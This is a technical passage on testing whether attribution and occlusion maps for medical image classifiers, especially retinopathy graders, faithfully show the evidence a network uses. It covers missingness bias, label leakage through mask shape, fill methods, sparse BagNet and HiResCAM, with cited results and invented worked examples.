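| Everything selected, nothing left over | 87.1% | 51.3% |

When the generator guesses the label first, the words it selects predict the label almost as well as the whole text does, but so do the words it leaves out. Yu and colleagues explain that such a generator can encode its guess in its selection, for example by selecting a full stop in positive reviews and a comma in negative ones. The complement predictor largely prevents this, because a code leaves the real evidence in the unselected words.

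The leftovers were still informative, though. The network predicted the right label from them about 73% of the time, compared with 51% when it had nothing to read. The limit of about eight words probably explains part of this. People who read the leftovers from the full system guessed the label correctly only 58% of the time, so the network found clues that they missed. An ophthalmologist who sees a healthy eye in an occluded photograph may be missing clues in the same way.

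An adversary measures how much evidence is left in the image, but the diagnosing network may use only a fraction of it. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) gives some indication of how much networks can differ. Its method, SEAMS, searches for a small region that preserves a trained network's output. The regions overlapped by about 0.6 when the search was repeated on the same network, but by only 0.13 between a vision transformer and a convolutional network. Part of the 0.6 may arise because the search always starts from the same uniform mask and so tends to find the same region, even if the picture contains several that would do. Even so, the gap is a good reason not to assume that two networks use the same evidence.

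The most informative check is therefore to score the occluded photographs with both the diagnosing network and a new classifier trained on occluded photographs. If neither detects disease, the map has probably covered all the usable evidence. If the new classifier detects disease in many photographs but the diagnosing network detects none, the diagnosing network may have lost the ability to detect some of the remaining evidence, or may never have used it.

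One weakness of the new classifier is that it may learn to recognise diseased eyes by which parts of the image are missing. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that the choice of region can reveal the answer when the network that selects the region is trained together with the one that predicts from it. The paper's check, EVAL-X, uses a separate predictor trained to work from any subset of the input, so it can't learn patterns in how one particular map selects regions.

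### Whether every marked part counts

Suppose an eye has one microaneurysm, and the map covers it along with a patch of healthy tissue ten times as large. Hiding the whole region removes the disease from the image, so the occlusion loss is as low as it would be if the map marked only the microaneurysm. The drop in the score comes from hiding the whole region, so it doesn't show whether the model used the healthy patch.

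The sparsity penalty should trim the patch, but ExplAIn trained with such a penalty and its maps still marked far more than the lesions.

A tester can examine the parts of the marked region separately, but hiding them one at a time is not enough. In the eye with two microaneurysms, the map marks both lesions and a healthy patch. The model gives a probability of 0.94 with both lesions visible, 0.90 with one and 0.08 with neither, so hiding a single lesion barely changes the output. The tester can also hide the whole marked region and then restore one part. Restoring either lesion raises the probability from 0.08 to 0.90, while restoring only the healthy patch leaves it at 0.08.

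| Marked part | Hide only this part | Hide the whole map, then restore this part |
|---|---|---|
| First microaneurysm | 0.94 → 0.90 | 0.08 → 0.90 |
| Second microaneurysm | 0.94 → 0.90 | 0.08 → 0.90 |
| Healthy patch | 0.94 → 0.94 | 0.08 → 0.08 |

Hiding the two lesions and the healthy patch one at a time makes all three look nearly irrelevant, because each lesion makes up for the loss of the other. Restoring them one at a time distinguishes the lesions from the healthy patch.

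For a label that depends on a count, the pattern is reversed. In the eye with 84 haemorrhages, hiding one haemorrhage in the intact photograph removes the grade of severe, but restoring one to an otherwise clean retina does not bring it back. A tester who does not know how the model combines lesions should run both tests. This takes about 40 extra runs for a map with 20 separate parts.

### Necessary regions that are not sufficient

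If the output changes for the right reason, a low occlusion loss on a diseased eye shows that the marked region is necessary for the diagnosis, but not that it is sufficient. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) calls a cause that meets only the first condition necessary but insufficient, though the paper deals with ranges of input values rather than areas of a picture.

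A map can get a low occlusion loss even if it marks the wrong region. For example, a model might respond to lesions only if the photograph also shows the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. If the disc is missing, the model treats the photograph as unusable and answers "no disease". Hiding the disc would remove every diagnosis, so a map that marks only the disc would get a perfect occlusion loss. In an eye with dozens of haemorrhages, the disc may also be smaller than all the lesions together, in which case the sparsity penalty would favour marking the disc.

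The model depends on the disc, but no ophthalmologist would accept the disc as evidence of retinopathy. A sufficiency test exposes the mistake, because the model still answers "no disease" when shown only the disc.

Several recent methods look for sufficient regions directly. SEAMS keeps the classifier fixed and adjusts a mask for one image at a time. It builds a composite picture

$$\tilde x = M\odot x + M''\odot x_{\text{dist}} + N\odot x_{\text{blur}},\qquad M+M''+N=1$$

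where $M$ keeps pixels of the original $x$. The rest comes from a blurred copy and from a distractor, which is another copy of the same picture after strong warping, flipping and recolouring. The search minimises

$$\|g(\tilde x)-g(x)\|^2+\lambda\alpha$$

Here $g$ is the output to preserve, and $\alpha$ sets roughly how much of the picture the mask may keep. The first term averages over small random changes to the composite, so that the region works in more than one exact position.

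Trędowicz and colleagues then kept only the top 10% of pixels and filled in the rest with estimated values. The networks still gave the original class an average probability of 74% and 76%, compared with 56% and 59% for the best competing method. Results varied a lot between pictures (the standard deviation was about 25 points). They also applied SEAMS to photographs from infants with retinopathy of prematurity. In the examples shown, the masks followed the course and thickness of the vessels and the border of the area that vessels had not yet reached.

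Trędowicz and colleagues caution that the regions are sufficient only together with the filling around them. In retinal photographs, the filling could supply some of the evidence that the mask left out, because a warped copy of an eye with many haemorrhages still contains haemorrhages.

Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2026), in *Med-CAM*, apply a similar search to medical classifiers. For each image, they train a small network from scratch, which takes a few seconds, to produce a mask. The classifier has to give the same diagnosis from the visible part as from the whole image, with similar internal activity. The diagnosis also has to stay the same when random content replaces the background, and penalties keep the mask small, crisp and smooth. One of their test sets was IDRiD, where the classifier was right on 79% of test photographs. In an eye with moderate retinopathy, the mask kept a very small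 group of pixels with microaneurysms and early exudates, and in an eye with proliferative retinopathy it kept large lesions.

Masking also made the classifiers more confident. Average confidence rose from 85% to 96% on microscope images of breast tissue, and from 75% to 93% on photographs of skin lesions. Suhail and colleagues count this as an improvement, but a region that reproduced the model's behaviour exactly would have left confidence unchanged. One term of their loss rewards confidence in the predicted class, so the search probably favours masks that hide evidence against the diagnosis. A doctor would then see the evidence for melanoma but none of the features that lowered the model's confidence in it.

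The Med-CAM paper describes its masks as the minimal evidence necessary for the output, but its loss tests sufficiency, and its reported experiments do not hide the marked region to see whether the diagnosis changes. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) counts a set of regions as sufficient if it keeps more than 90% of the original score when everything else is blurred. It looks for the minimal sets and notes that one image often has several. In the eye with two microaneurysms, either one alone keeps the score at 0.90, which is 96% of the original 0.94, so the smallest sufficient map marks just one, while the occlusion loss requires a map that marks both.

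Each kind of test therefore catches errors that the other misses. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) combines them by defining a complete explanation as a region that is both sufficient and necessary and has no smaller part that is both. For "at least mild" in the two-lesion eye, that region is exactly the two microaneurysms. The healthy patch is excluded because the map is still sufficient and necessary without it, and one lesion alone fails because it is not necessary. Finding such a region requires testing many candidates, but a map from occlusion training provides only one.

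### New patients

A network sees each training photograph many times, so a low loss on those photographs may reflect details that it has memorised. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) give a strong example from text classification in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*. They had a generator select 10% of each beer review at random. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews but did poorly on new ones. A predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% on the same training fragments, so the fragments contained little information about the reviewer's opinion.

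Liu and colleagues blame meaningless patterns in the fragments that happened to correlate with the labels. An occlusion loss carries the same kind of risk, because it also involves training a network on the output of a selection process. The loss on the training data is therefore weak evidence by itself, and developers should compute it on patients whose photographs were not used in training.

They should also try photographs from another hospital. ExplAIn's grading accuracy fell from 94% in France to 75% in India, and whatever caused the fall may have affected its maps too. Even with new patients, an average can hide failures in a small group. If 2% of eyes have new vessels and the map always misses them, the average loss barely changes, though these patients need treatment most urgently.

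### A shortcut passes if the model marks it

A model can satisfy all of these premises and still diagnose from something unrelated to the disease. In the hospital with the dusty lens, the classifier's score for "at least moderate" was 0.15 with the smudge covered and 0.91 with the haemorrhages covered. With a squared loss, a map on the smudge has a loss of 0.02 and a map on the haemorrhages has a loss of 0.83. Occlusion training would therefore move the map from the lesions to the smudge. The sparsity penalty would also be lower for the smudge, since one faint speck is smaller than a dozen haemorrhages.

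The map correctly marks the smudge as the evidence the model uses, but the loss does not discourage this shortcut. An all-zero target can even reinforce it. After the software hides the smudge, the photograph still shows haemorrhages, but the target labels the eye healthy. If the diagnosing network scores its own occluded images, each such photograph trains it to ignore visible disease.

An adversary would remove that fault. It would learn to recognise the remaining haemorrhages, so the map would have to cover them too. But the smudge would stay on the map, because the adversary can also use it. An ophthalmologist would then see well-marked haemorrhages and a small smudge at the edge, and might well take the smudge for a harmless error even though it is the main basis of the diagnosis.

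The published results contain similar cases. Yu and colleagues' full system had to name the relation between "software" and "company" in a sentence about someone working to pay off college loans. Those two words were enough to identify the relation, but the system also selected "working" and "loans". Yu and colleagues suspect that the data set is biased, so that irrelevant words happen to correlate with the answer. GAIN had trouble with boats away from water in the pictures that Li and colleagues collected, which fits the same pattern.

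Changing the weights of the loss will not fix this, because training on image-level labels rewards the use of a smudge as much as a haemorrhage if both predict the grade equally well. The information needed to tell them apart has to come from outside the training data. A doctor who inspects the maps may recognise a lens artefact, or the hospital can collect photographs in which the shortcut and the disease do not occur together, for example by photographing a few dozen routine patients with the dusty camera. If the model reports moderate retinopathy in eyes that ophthalmologists have graded healthy, and stops doing so once the lens is clean, the smudge caused the error.

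## When the model reacts to the mask and not to the missing lesion

Hiding a haemorrhage in a photograph removes the haemorrhage but also adds a blank patch that no real retina has. If the diagnosis then goes from moderate retinopathy to healthy, either change could be the cause. When images are masked only after training, the model has usually never encountered such a patch, so its reaction is hard to predict. Occlusion training puts a patch in almost every image of a diseased eye, and with an all-zero target the correct answer for those masked images is always "healthy".

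### A classifier that looks for holes

A network could diagnose ordinary photographs well but output 0 for every label whenever part of the picture is blank. This rule would not raise its classification loss, because the original photographs have no blank parts. Its occlusion loss would be zero whatever the map marks.

The sparsity penalty makes this worse. A blank square of 10 by 10 pixels in the corner of a 448 by 448 photograph covers about 0.05% of it. With a sparsity weight of 0.1, marking it adds 0.00005 to the loss, about a twentieth of the 0.001 added by marking a dozen haemorrhages that cover 1% of the photograph. Marking the square also lowers the occlusion loss just as much. Once every hole brings the score to zero, the occlusion loss has no gradient left to move the map towards the lesions.

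A real network would probably rely partly on the lesions and partly on the hole. ExplAIn's four losses don't discourage reliance on the hole, because its auxiliary head never trains on a photograph with both a hole and a disease label. This might partly explain why ExplAIn's maps mark too much, since a head that averages its features over a coarse grid would detect a large hole more easily than a tiny one. The low sparsity weight could also explain the extra area.

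Partial targets give some protection. When the software hides the sofa but the dog still counts as correct, the loss penalizes a network that answers "nothing here" to every hole. A scorer that was trained and frozen beforehand can't learn to answer this way, but it may still react to holes because they are unfamiliar.

### Hiding the wrong region on purpose

A simple control exposes the hole detector:

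1. Take diseased photographs that the model flags correctly, from patients outside the training data.
2. Hide the marked region and record the new score.
3. Go back to the original photograph, hide a region of the same size and shape somewhere else, with the same fill, and record that score too.
4. Compare the two. The diagnosis should fall in step 2 and stand in step 3.

The scores below are invented.

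| Model | Nothing hidden | Marked region hidden | Same shape hidden elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the lesions | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| Detects holes | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Does some of both | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

All three models have a low occlusion loss, and only the last column separates them. For the third model, a hole over healthy tissue already produces 0.40 of the 0.85 drop. The lesions don't necessarily account for exactly the other 0.45, because the two effects need not add up, but the low loss clearly overstates how good the map is.

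A comparison mask needs to match the marked region in compactness as well as area. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) hid random parts of bird photographs from the CUB-200 collection and trained new networks on what remained. With half of each picture hidden, accuracy was 71% when the missing pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed a single rectangle. Neither mask used any knowledge of the network or the bird. Scattered masking leaves visible neighbours that usually resemble the hidden pixels. If a tester compared a compact marked region with scattered random pixels, the marked region would seem important just because it was compact.

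The easiest way to match shapes is to move the mask, for example by flipping it from top to bottom, or to use another patient's map. The new mask may cover a real lesion, and then a fall in the score is legitimate. Testers can avoid this by using photographs in which experts have outlined the lesions. A map that covers half the retina leaves no room for a second region of the same size, but such a map has failed as an explanation anyway.

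### What networks do with holes they have never seen

The hole detector is an invented extreme, but ordinary networks already tend to react to the mask before any occlusion training. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) tested networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, by blacking out 16-by-16-pixel squares of the images. A standard convolutional network, ResNet-50, soon changed its answers, even when the squares covered the least important parts of the picture first. Its new answers shifted towards a few classes such as "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton", which describe the pattern of black squares better than the photograph. With a quarter of the picture hidden, its wrong answers were mostly unrelated to what was still visible.

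Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias. One of their smaller experiments used an objective very close to an occlusion loss. For each picture, an optimiser adjusted a mask to lower the network's score while hiding as little as possible. Although the optimiser did lower the score, blacking out the patches its masks ranked highest changed ResNet-50's answers only about as fast as blacking out random patches.

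In another experiment, they covered the people in photographs that also contained other objects and checked whether the network still reported those objects. ResNet-50 was more likely to change its answers about them than a vision transformer, a network that cuts the picture into patches and processes each one as a separate item, called a token. The equivalent test for a diagnostic model would be to hide the haemorrhages and check whether it still reports the exudates.

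These results don't show whether a hole would raise or lower a retinal classifier's score, because such a classifier has no class for crossword puzzles. A black patch might look like a haemorrhage and raise the score. If the patch lowers the score instead, the occlusion loss starts out low because of the patch itself and not the missing lesion, so the loss does little to move the map.

### Making holes familiar

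The obvious remedy is to train the network on images with parts hidden. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea in a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The tester computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images with their original labels. If the removed pixels were the informative ones, the new network should do badly.

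As a control, Hooker and colleagues replaced pixels chosen at random. ResNet-50 classified 76.7% of intact ImageNet pictures correctly, but only 0.5% when 90% of the pixels were replaced. A network retrained on such pictures got 63.5%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information needed, and most of the original drop came from unfamiliar input. Three common methods for mapping which pixels matter to a network seemed to work without retraining. After retraining, removing the pixels they ranked highest lowered accuracy no more than removing random ones, and often less.

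Hooker and colleagues conclude that a replacement value is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it that way. In ROAR, every picture keeps its label, so a masked region by itself should carry no information about the label. Occlusion training also makes masked regions familiar, but with an all-zero target it teaches the network to associate them with health.

The fix is to add occluded photographs whose label does not change. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with a random half of the patches blacked out and the labels kept, and it then held on to its answers for much longer. In occlusion training, the equivalent is to hide random regions of diseased eyes and keep the disease label. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the occluded diseased photographs have the marked region hidden, with a target of 0, and the rest have a random region hidden, with a target of 1. A network that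 reacts only to the hole has to give one score $s$ to all of them, and its mean squared loss is

$$q\,s^2+(1-q)(1-s)^2$$

A model that reacts only to the mask minimizes its loss at $s=1-q$, where the loss is $q(1-q)$. In standard occlusion training, $q=1$ and the loss is zero. With an even mix, the loss is 0.25, and the model can reduce it only by detecting whether the lesions are still visible.

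If the random holes are rectangles and the map's holes are irregular, the network can learn that irregular holes mean healthy instead of responding to the missing lesion. Using maps from other patients to make the random holes solves most of this problem, since both kinds of hole then have the same range of shapes. Some borrowed masks will cover the only microaneurysm in an eye and make the kept label wrong. If masks cover 1% of the photograph and lesions fall at random, this happens to about one in a hundred eyes with a single microaneurysm, which should do little harm to training. If masks cover 15%, it happens to about one in seven.

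A tester who uses ROAR retrains the network, and so studies a different network from the one that makes the diagnosis. Adding random holes to the images during occlusion training avoids this problem, because the network that learns to ignore the holes is the same one used for diagnosis.

### When the shape of the mask gives the answer away

Training a model on occluded images can leak the label through the holes, because the holes come from a map that depends on the image.

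*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a network must decide whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good map marks the object, so removing the marked pixels blanks out part of the left or right side. A network retrained on these pictures can infer the answer from the position of the blank, even though the object is gone. ROAR would then score a perfect map as a bad one, because accuracy stays high.

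They split what an altered image $x'$ reveals about the class $C$ into three parts, with $M$ for the mask:

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

$I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The first term on the right is the information the image provides when the mask is already known, which is what a tester wants to measure. The second is the information the mask provides by itself. The third is the information the mask would still add when the altered image is known. If the fill makes the hole obvious, the altered image already reveals the mask, so the third term is zero and everything the mask reveals counts as if it were evidence left in the picture.

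To see how large the second term gets, Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks for pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The masks were black and white patterns with none of the original pixels. With the most revealing kind of map, the network identified the right class almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full pictures. Part of this is harmless, since a mask that follows the outline of a horse looks like a horse. But a tester can't tell from a retrained network's accuracy whether it used the outline or the remaining pixels.

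Jethani and colleagues found an even more extreme case in systems that train the map and the classifier together. A selector chooses some pixels, all the others are hidden, and a predictor classifies what is left. An occlusion loss does the opposite, hiding the chosen pixels and keeping the rest. One such system, L2X, classified handwritten digits from a single pixel with 96.0% accuracy. No single pixel holds that much information. The selector had identified the digit from the whole image and encoded it in its choice of pixel, in effect using one position for "3" and another for "7".

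Their separate network, EVAL-X, does not learn the code because it trains on images with a random half of the pixels hidden. When given only the single pixel that L2X selected from each image, it was 11.4% accurate, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

The same thing happened with chest X-rays. The task was to separate enlarged hearts from normal ones, with about equal numbers of each. A network that saw the full X-ray was right 78.0% of the time.

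| Images and method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of the separate network |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| Digits, REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| Chest X-rays, L2X | 75.0% | 54.0% |

REAL-X is Jethani and colleagues' own method, whose predictor trains only on random masks. Two radiologists compared the selections of four methods on 50 X-rays, and REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, against 3.57 for L2X. The low scores in the last column may exaggerate the problem a little. A network trained with half of each image visible has rarely been given just one pixel or a few small squares, and could do badly on them even if they held real evidence. But the gap between 96% and 11% is far too wide for this to be the main reason for the low scores.

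In a screening programme, the leak occurs without any code. Most eyes are healthy and should have an empty map, so their occluded photographs have no hole, while those of diseased eyes do. If a tester trains a new classifier on occluded photographs with their original labels, to find out whether any evidence is left, it can reach perfect accuracy with the rule "a hole means disease", even if the map has covered every lesion. An adversary trained in the same way would learn the same rule, and the map would then grow into healthy tissue to hide evidence that does not exist. A network trained with the revised target therefore learns to treat a hole as a sign of health, while one trained with the original label learns to treat it as a sign of disease. Adding holes from other patients' maps to the photographs of healthy eyes removes most of the clue in both cases.

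Because Formby and colleagues' system is trained jointly, its classifier could learn to read the class from the outline of the visible region. Scoring their masks with a network trained on random masks would show how much of the accuracy depends on the outline.

### What to put in the hole

A good fill removes the lesion completely and leaves no sign that anything is missing, but every fill in common use fails to do one or the other.

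| Fill | What it removes | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Black | All detail | A dark patch with sharp edges |
| Mean colour | All detail | A flat patch of a single colour |
| Blur | Fine detail, but large lesions survive as smudges | Softer edges, and no sharp vessels |
| Noise | All detail | A grainy patch unlike any tissue |
| Average of neighbouring pixels, plus slight noise | Detail inside the hole | A smooth patch that blends into its surroundings |
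| Dropped transformer tokens | Whole patches | Missing positions, but no false pixels |
| Generated healthy tissue | The lesion, if the generator works | Possibly none that a person could see |

Changing the mask's colour helps little. Jain and colleagues repeated their experiments with the mean colour, a random colour for each picture and a random colour for each pixel, and the results closely matched those for black. Blur reduced the bias but didn't remove it. It also leaves some of the evidence in place, since people could still roughly tell what a completely blurred picture showed. In retinopathy, blur would probably erase microaneurysms but leave large haemorrhages visible.

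Poolpol and colleagues saw how much the fill matters in breast MRI. They compared the area under the deletion curve for Grad-CAM's ranking with the area for a random order, where a lower value means a faster fall in confidence. With black patches, the areas were 0.347 for Grad-CAM and 0.355 for the random order, so the map looked hardly better than chance. When they instead removed patches by stopping the transformer from attending to them, the areas were 0.336 and 0.512. Grad-CAM's area barely changed, but the random order's area rose because black patches had been disrupting the prediction wherever they fell.

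Removing tokens is the cleanest of these options for testing a trained transformer, but it suits occlusion training less well. A token is either present or absent, which is the hard cut-off that leaves the map without a gradient. Jain and colleagues had to use black pixels for their optimised masks for this reason. The remaining tokens also keep their position information, so a transformer trained with an all-zero target could in principle learn that a gap means "healthy".

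Formby and colleagues chose noise because plain occlusion shifts the input too far from normal images. They draw random values, scale them to the spread of the image's pixel values and add the image's mean. This roughly preserves overall brightness and contrast but not texture, so a network could easily learn to detect the grain. Their training gives some protection because the classifier must predict the original class for both the noisy and the intact version, so it doesn't learn to treat noise as a sign that nothing is there.

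Rong and colleagues designed a fill to hide the mask. They set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four that share a side and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. Where missing pixels touch, their equations depend on each other, so the software solves them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't detect the exact averages. A small network trained to find the filled pixels made almost no mistakes when they were filled with the mean colour, and many more with this fill.

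The fill also made the tests agree better. Rong and colleagues ranked eight kinds of map twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. With the mean colour, the two rankings were essentially unrelated after retraining, with a correlation of −0.01. With the new fill, the correlation was 0.61. The new fill also raised the correlation between rankings with and without retraining, from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one kind of map from more than an hour to 33 seconds. They called the resulting method ROAD, for "remove and debias".

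ROAD still scores some mask shapes better than others. Song and colleagues blurred finished attribution maps, which can't add information about the network. Blurring still improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD, apparently because blurred maps produce more compact holes. An occlusion loss may also favour compact holes, so a map that turns into smooth blobs during training does not necessarily locate the evidence more accurately.

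Filling the masked area with averages of neighbouring pixels suits lesions because the score stays high until the map covers the rim as well as the middle. If the map misses the rim of a haemorrhage, the averages come from dark pixels and the haemorrhage reappears. With a black or mean-colour fill, a half-covered lesion might already look different enough for the model to miss it.

Of the ways to fill a hidden area, generated tissue comes closest to looking real. The software described earlier, which painted over marked spots with the surrounding retina to search for further lesions, used a simple form of this. *GANMEX* (2020) makes the reference image for a map with a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce images that a second can't tell from real ones. Occlusion with these references had the best overall score in its ROAR comparison. But a ROAR score measures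 whether a map found informative pixels, so a generated retina could score well and still be medically wrong.

The generator can change findings outside the masked region. Suppose a photograph of an eye shows two haemorrhages, the map marks only one, and the generator redraws the whole photograph as healthy. The second haemorrhage disappears too, so the disease score drops to nearly zero. The occlusion loss is then low, as it would be for a complete map, and training never pushes the model to mark the second haemorrhage. Copying the original pixels back everywhere outside the masked region prevents this.

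The generator can also add disease. If it was trained on a mixture of patients, it has learned that eyes with exudates usually have microaneurysms, and it may paint one into the gap. The score then stays high even though the map covered the real lesion, and training spreads the map into healthy tissue to lower the score. Training the generator only on background images makes this less likely, but it could still complete a half-covered haemorrhage from the visible rim.

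Three checks would catch most of these faults. The first is to repaint random parts of photographs of healthy eyes. The disease score should stay low, and if it rises, the generator is adding something that looks like disease. The second is the random-mask control again, which repaints healthy parts of diseased eyes and should not change the diagnosis. It is still needed because a network may detect traces of the generator that no person can see. In the third, an ophthalmologist grades a mix of repainted and untouched photographs without knowing which is which. If the ophthalmologist still finds retinopathy after the software has painted over every outlined lesion, the all-zero target is wrong for those photographs, and training on them would teach the model to overlook disease.

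## Models whose diagnosis is computed from the marked evidence

An occlusion loss makes a network more likely to base its diagnosis on the evidence it marks, but does not guarantee it. A network can finish training with a low loss and still take some of its evidence from outside the map. Some designers instead build the network so that its score is a simple, fixed function of the map. The score then can't change unless the map does, and this holds for every image, including those from a new hospital. But the guarantee covers only the step from map to score, so its value depends on how the network produces the map from the photograph.

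### The sparse BagNet

*Sparse Activations for Interpretable Disease Grading* (Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues, 2023) describes such a network for retinopathy. Each cell in a network's final grid depends on a part of the photograph called its receptive field. In an ordinary network, each 3 by 3 filter mixes a position with its neighbours, so after dozens of layers the receptive field covers a large part of the photograph. The retinopathy network is based on BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50 that replaces many of these filters with 1 by 1 filters, which do not mix positions. Each cell's receptive field is therefore only 33 by 33 pixels, about 0.4% of a 512 by 512 photograph.

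The network computes a score in three steps:

1. For each patch, it computes a list of features. The patches overlap, starting 8 pixels apart.
2. A linear layer turns the features into one number per class, the patch's evidence for that class. These numbers form the class evidence map $A_c$, in which $A_c^{ij}$ is the value of the cell in row $i$ and column $j$.
3. The average of the map's $N$ by $N$ cells is the score $s_c$ for the class, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

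The original BagNet averaged the features first and applied the linear layer afterwards. As with CAM, the order makes no difference to the score.

The maps were cluttered, with positive and negative values all over the retina, so Djoumessi and colleagues added an L1 penalty, $\lambda\sum|A_c^{ij}|$, to the cross-entropy. For a given score, this sum is at least $N^2|s_c|$, and it reaches that minimum only when all the values have the same sign. The penalty therefore discourages positive and negative values that cancel out, but it does not favour one strong patch over ten patches a tenth as strong.

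They trained and tested the network on 45,923 photographs from a public competition. The task was to detect retinopathy of at least moderate grade.

| Network | Accuracy | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Localisation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.810 | 0.993 | – |
| BagNet without the penalty | 0.936 | 0.957 | 0.779 | 0.991 | 0.219 |
| Sparse BagNet | 0.928 | 0.937 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 0.791 |

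Localisation precision here is the share of patches with positive evidence that contain a lesion marked by an ophthalmologist, measured on 15 photographs. A patch counts as correct if a lesion lies anywhere inside it, so the figure isn't comparable with ExplAIn's pixel-by-pixel precision. When the ophthalmologist re-examined the apparent false alarms, she decided that almost all of them probably contained a lesion she had missed. She knew the network had flagged them, which may have influenced her.

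The price is sensitivity. The small patches cost about three percentage points compared with ResNet-50, and the penalty cost about three more.

Performance suffered much more when the network had to assign one of the five grades. The sparse BagNet graded none of the eyes with severe retinopathy correctly and called about 95% of them moderate. Djoumessi and colleagues suggest that the architecture was not designed for the larger lesions of the advanced grades. But the version without the penalty uses patches of the same size and graded 52% of the severe eyes correctly, so the penalty must have caused much of the failure. Overall accuracy fell only from 0.864 to 0.850 because about 3% of the photographs showed severe retinopathy.

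### With ophthalmologists

In June 2024, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues posted a follow-up, *An Inherently Interpretable AI model improves Screening Speed and Accuracy*, in which they gave the sparse BagNet the harder task of detecting even mild retinopathy. The BagNet reached an accuracy of 0.906 and an AUC of 0.904, compared with 0.914 and 0.935 for ResNet-50. Without retraining, each network was more accurate than the other on five of ten photograph collections from other sources.

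Localisation precision rose to 0.960 on 65 photographs. It ranged from 0.664 to 0.965 on the outside collections that had lesion annotations. Three ophthalmologists marked the 65 photographs and the team pooled their marks, so fewer lesions went unmarked than with a single reader. The team did not measure what share of the lesions the network found.

Six ophthalmologists then judged whether eyes had retinopathy, with three levels of help. Each set of 60 photographs had equal numbers of healthy eyes, mild cases and moderate cases, and the team chose the photographs so that the network was right on 75% of them.

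| Help from the network | Accuracy | Accuracy on mild eyes | Time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 48.3% | 15.2 s |
| Its diagnosis and confidence | 75.8% | 61.7% | 15.9 s |
| The same, with boxes around the strongest patches | 78.6% | 73.3% | 11.7 s |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the diagnosis itself, which made the doctors about as accurate as the network alone. The further gain from the boxes could be due to chance, even on eyes with mild disease (p = 0.13). The saving in time is statistically much clearer, although practice may explain part of it if the doctors worked through the three conditions in the order listed. Three of the six doctors also co-wrote the study. The team detected no loss of accuracy on photographs that the network had got wrong, but each set had only 15 of these.

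### What HiResCAM proves

Many ordinary networks have a last step as exact as BagNet's averaging step. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, worked out when a map from such a network adds up to the score.

Their starting point is a flaw in Grad-CAM, which averages the gradients over a whole grid before multiplying them by the activity in each cell. HiResCAM multiplies first, cell by cell, and then sums over the grids:

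$$\text{HiResCAM}_m=\sum_f \frac{\partial s_m}{\partial A^f}\odot A^f$$

In an invented example, a network has one grid with two cells:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | 1 | 4 |
| Gradient | 3 | −1 |
| HiResCAM: gradient × activity | 3 | −4 |
| Grad-CAM: average gradient (1) × activity | 1 | 4 |

Grad-CAM marks the second cell most strongly, although that cell lowered the score. If a single fully connected layer follows the last filter layer, the score is a weighted sum of the cells' activities plus a constant. The gradients are then the weights, so the HiResCAM values are exactly the terms of that sum.

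The proof covers only networks that end this way, and only maps taken at the last filter layer. If the network averages each grid before the final layer, as ResNets do, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all give the same map up to a constant factor. If the network ends in several fully connected layers, none of the three methods has a guarantee.

On PASCAL VOC 2012, Grad-CAM's maps overlapped the outlined objects slightly more than HiResCAM's did. The mean overlap was 31.8% against 29.1% on one network and 29.4% against 28.9% on another. People who compared the maps also tended to find Grad-CAM's more focused on the object. Draelos and Carin argue that neither result counts in favour of Grad-CAM, because both concern how well the maps locate the object, not how faithfully they show what the network used.

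### Where the evidence in a cell comes from

By this proof, the map of an ordinary ResNet-50 is as exact as that of a BagNet, since both add up to the score. The two networks differ in what a single cell depends on. HiResCAM's guarantee applies to the cells of the last grid. The software displays the result by stretching that grid over the photograph, which assumes that each cell represents the tissue beneath it. Draelos and Carin call this assumption acceptable because typical networks preserve spatial relationships, but their proof does not cover it.

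Suppose a deep network grades an eye with exudates near the top of the retina. Its map is blank except for one cell over the optic disc, which supplies the entire score. An occlusion test gives these invented results:

| What the tester hides | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 |
| The optic disc | 2.9 |
| The exudates | 0.2 |

The map's values add up correctly, but it highlights the wrong place. The cell's receptive field includes the exudates, and the earlier layers moved their signal to the disc. Classification training doesn't discourage this, because the average over the grid is the same wherever the signal ends up.

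A BagNet with 33-pixel patches computes each patch's evidence only from the pixels inside that patch. Replacing everything outside the patch therefore leaves its evidence unchanged, and a marked patch must contain whatever produced its value.

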